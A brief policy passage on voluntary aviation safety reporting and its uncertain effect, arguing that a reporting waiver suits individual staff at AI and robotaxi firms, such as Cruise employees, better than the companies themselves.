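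It is difficult to measure how many lives reporting has saved. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The regulator attributes this to a joint programme with the industry that uses safety data to choose improvements, along with new aircraft and new rules, so reporting explains only part of the fall. Because the reports are voluntary, a rise in their number may mean only that more people are reporting.

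Extending the waiver to AI companies would be a mistake because a company may have profited for months from running an unsafe service, while a pilot gains little from an error. The waiver would suit individual employees better, such as remote assistants, nurses and test engineers. A confidential channel to an independent body would have given any Cruise staff who knew about the dragging a way to report it.
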